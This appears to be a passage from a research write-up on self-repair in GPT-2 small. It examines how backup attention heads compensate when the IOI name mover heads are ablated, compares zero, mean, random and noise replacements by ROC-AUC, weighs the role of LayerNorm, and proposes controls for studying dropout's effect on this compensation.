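For each of GPT-2 small's name movers, the researchers took the head's values on two IOI sentences with the names swapped and checked how often its mean value fell between them. For the typical pair, the mean was very close to the midpoint. But it fell outside the range on 40% of pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9, so mean ablation is a much less uniform intervention for head 9.6.

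The 40% does not mean that these states are impossible, because a value outside the range for one pair may still occur on other sentences. The figure also does not apply exactly to the original knockout, because Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names.

### Does the backup response survive a change of ablation?

The compensation appears with both mean and zero ablation, and conditional co-ablation identifies the known backups with all four replacements that Gong and colleagues tried. For the random-output and noise replacements, they drew one sample per head and used it both with and without the name movers, so resampling could not cause a difference between the two conditions.

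| Replacement | Effect of ablating one head in the intact model | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Average | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Random output | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Noise | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The figures are ROC-AUCs for picking out the eight known backups. The ordinary ablation effect depends much more on the replacement than conditional co-ablation does. The stable scores in the last column show that the same heads stand out under each replacement, but those heads can still compensate by different amounts. For instance, head 10.6's contribution tripled when zeros replaced the name movers' outputs but barely changed under the graded exchange of names.

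When Gong and colleagues removed other heads that matter equally, the backups did not stand out. If the backups were reacting only to an unusual state, they should have stood out in those cases too.

Their partial-removal experiment also counts against this explanation. Removing a quarter of the name movers' output should leave the model much closer to its normal state than removing all of it, but the length of the backups' outputs still rose to 103.8% of normal. It reached 107.7% at half, 111.4% at three quarters and 115.0% at full removal. About a quarter of the full response therefore appeared at the first step, with no sign that it required an extreme intervention.

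Together with the test that held the scales fixed, this suggests that most of the response from GPT-2 small's known backups is real. The same is not true of self-repair in general. For heads in the last layer of the Pythia models, all of the self-repair comes from normalisation, and normalisation could account for a large share of it for other late heads.

### Controls for a study of dropout

These side effects could distort a comparison of models trained with and without dropout. If dropout changes the norm of the residual stream, or how much heads agree, it will also change how much normalisation compensates for an ablation. Researchers should therefore measure compensation both with the normalisation scales free to change and with them fixed at their values from the intact model.

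Rushing and Nanda also suggest avoiding zero ablation or using path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. For example, researchers could hide the name movers' output from later heads but leave it in the stream that the final LayerNorm receives. Reporting the size of the compensation under at least two kinds of replacement would show whether a difference between models depends on the method.

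Even with the scales fixed, a model can seem to compensate more only because the ablation does less damage to its later layers. Self-repair is the sum of all later changes, so it includes this damage as well as any compensation. Dropout training may reduce the damage, because the model has often had to work with missing activations and an ablation is less unusual for it. Suppose the backup heads in both models respond equally to an ablation, adding 0.2 to the right logit. If damage elsewhere lowers that logit by 0.05 in the dropout model and by 0.2 in the other, self-repair is 0.15 in the first and zero in the second.

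Removing other, equally important heads would help to distinguish general robustness from stronger backups for the name movers. A model that is merely more robust should also lose less performance when those heads are removed, whereas one with stronger backups should differ mainly when the name movers are removed.

Researchers could also imitate dropout by setting a name mover's attention to "Mary" to zero and multiplying its other attention weights by 1/0.9, as attention dropout at a rate of 0.1 does. Changes like this occur throughout training for a model trained at that rate, so its response would show what it learned to do when a name mover fails. Applying the same change to a model trained without dropout would show how much of that response develops anyway.
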